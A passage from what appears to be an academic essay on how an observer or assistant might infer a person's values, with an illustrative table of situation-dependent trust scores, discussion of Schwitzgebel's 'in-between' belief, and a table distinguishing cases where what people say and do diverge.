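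A program may not need an explicit map of values to make such predictions. A language model trained on enough human writing could probably guess the cousin's view too. The paper argues in response that statistical methods will fail for personal situations and for events with no precedent, which is plausible, but it has no experiment to support this. Adding connections also gives the observer more to infer. Miriam might get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer requires it, and the observer can't tell which from a record of her appointments. If one of her beliefs is false, the observer also has to decide whether to serve the value she has or the one she would have if better informed.

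### Attitudes that do not form two sets

The man who grew up distrusting people from the neighbouring town might not have one old attitude and one new one. Suppose an observer scores his trust in them from −1 to 1 in each of four situations, once when he has to decide quickly and once when he has time to think.

| Situation | Quick decision | Slow decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lending his tools | 0.8 | 0.7 |
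| Hiring for his shop | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Buying a used car | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Letting his son stay overnight | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average | −0.03 | 0.05 |

A model with one automatic and one considered attitude would estimate both at about zero and so predict that he is nearly indifferent in all four situations, although he is not indifferent in any of them. The warning sign is that his scores differ a lot between situations but hardly at all between quick and slow decisions.

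The observer should first check whether one attitude can explain the table. The person being observed may be cautious about used cars and overnight stays whoever is involved. Comparing his behaviour towards people from his own town would show whether this is so. If the difference remains and has no common pattern, there may be no general fact about whether he trusts his neighbours.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind. He holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to act, speak, think and feel. When a person has only part of the pattern, it is misleading to say either that he has the belief or that he lacks it. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between" believing. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the man really trusts his neighbours, or which of two hidden attitudes is the real one. Gendler would look for an alief that conflicts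 with the man's belief, but the table gives little evidence of one, because his quick reactions and considered decisions mostly agree.

The best alternative is for an assistant to describe the pattern itself, for example that he happily lends tools to people from the town but won't buy a car from them. This description is accurate, but it does little to predict what he would do in a fifth situation, and such predictions are much of the reason to infer rewards. A third attitude might improve the fit, but a new situation could then seem to require a fourth. If the number of attitudes keeps growing as the observer adds situations, the model is only a list of his behaviour.

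### Telling the cases apart

Several of these cases can produce the same gap between what people say and what they do, so the observer needs to look at what changes the gap to tell them apart. Adding a third attitude fixes the model only when the person has a third evaluation that the observer can measure separately, such as how pleasant they find a drink.

| Case | Warning sign | Alternative | Would a third attitude help? |
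| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several voters | Firm choices that go in a circle | Separate rankings and a voting rule | Only with the voting rule |
| Addiction | Cues change choices but not enjoyment | Measure urge, pleasure and judgement separately | Yes |
| Still learning | The gap between choices and ratings shrinks with experience | A model of how the person learns | No |
| Changed by the system | Preferences shift after exposure, but not in a group without it | A model of how preferences change, with limits on influence | No |
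| Formed by asking | Answers vary with wording, then follow the first choice | Record that there is no settled preference | No |
| Emotional action | No interest in other ways to get the same result | Link the emotion to the action, with no reward for the result | No |
| Role or norm | Choices change with the role, not with time pressure | Rules about permissible actions | Not if it only evaluates outcomes |
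| Missing concept | The same mistake wherever the concept applies | Infer the person's picture of the situation, or explain the option | No |
| Dependent values | News about one thing changes choices about another | A map of what the person values for the sake of what | No |
| Varies by situation | Large differences between situations, small ones between quick and slow decisions | A description of behaviour in each situation | No |
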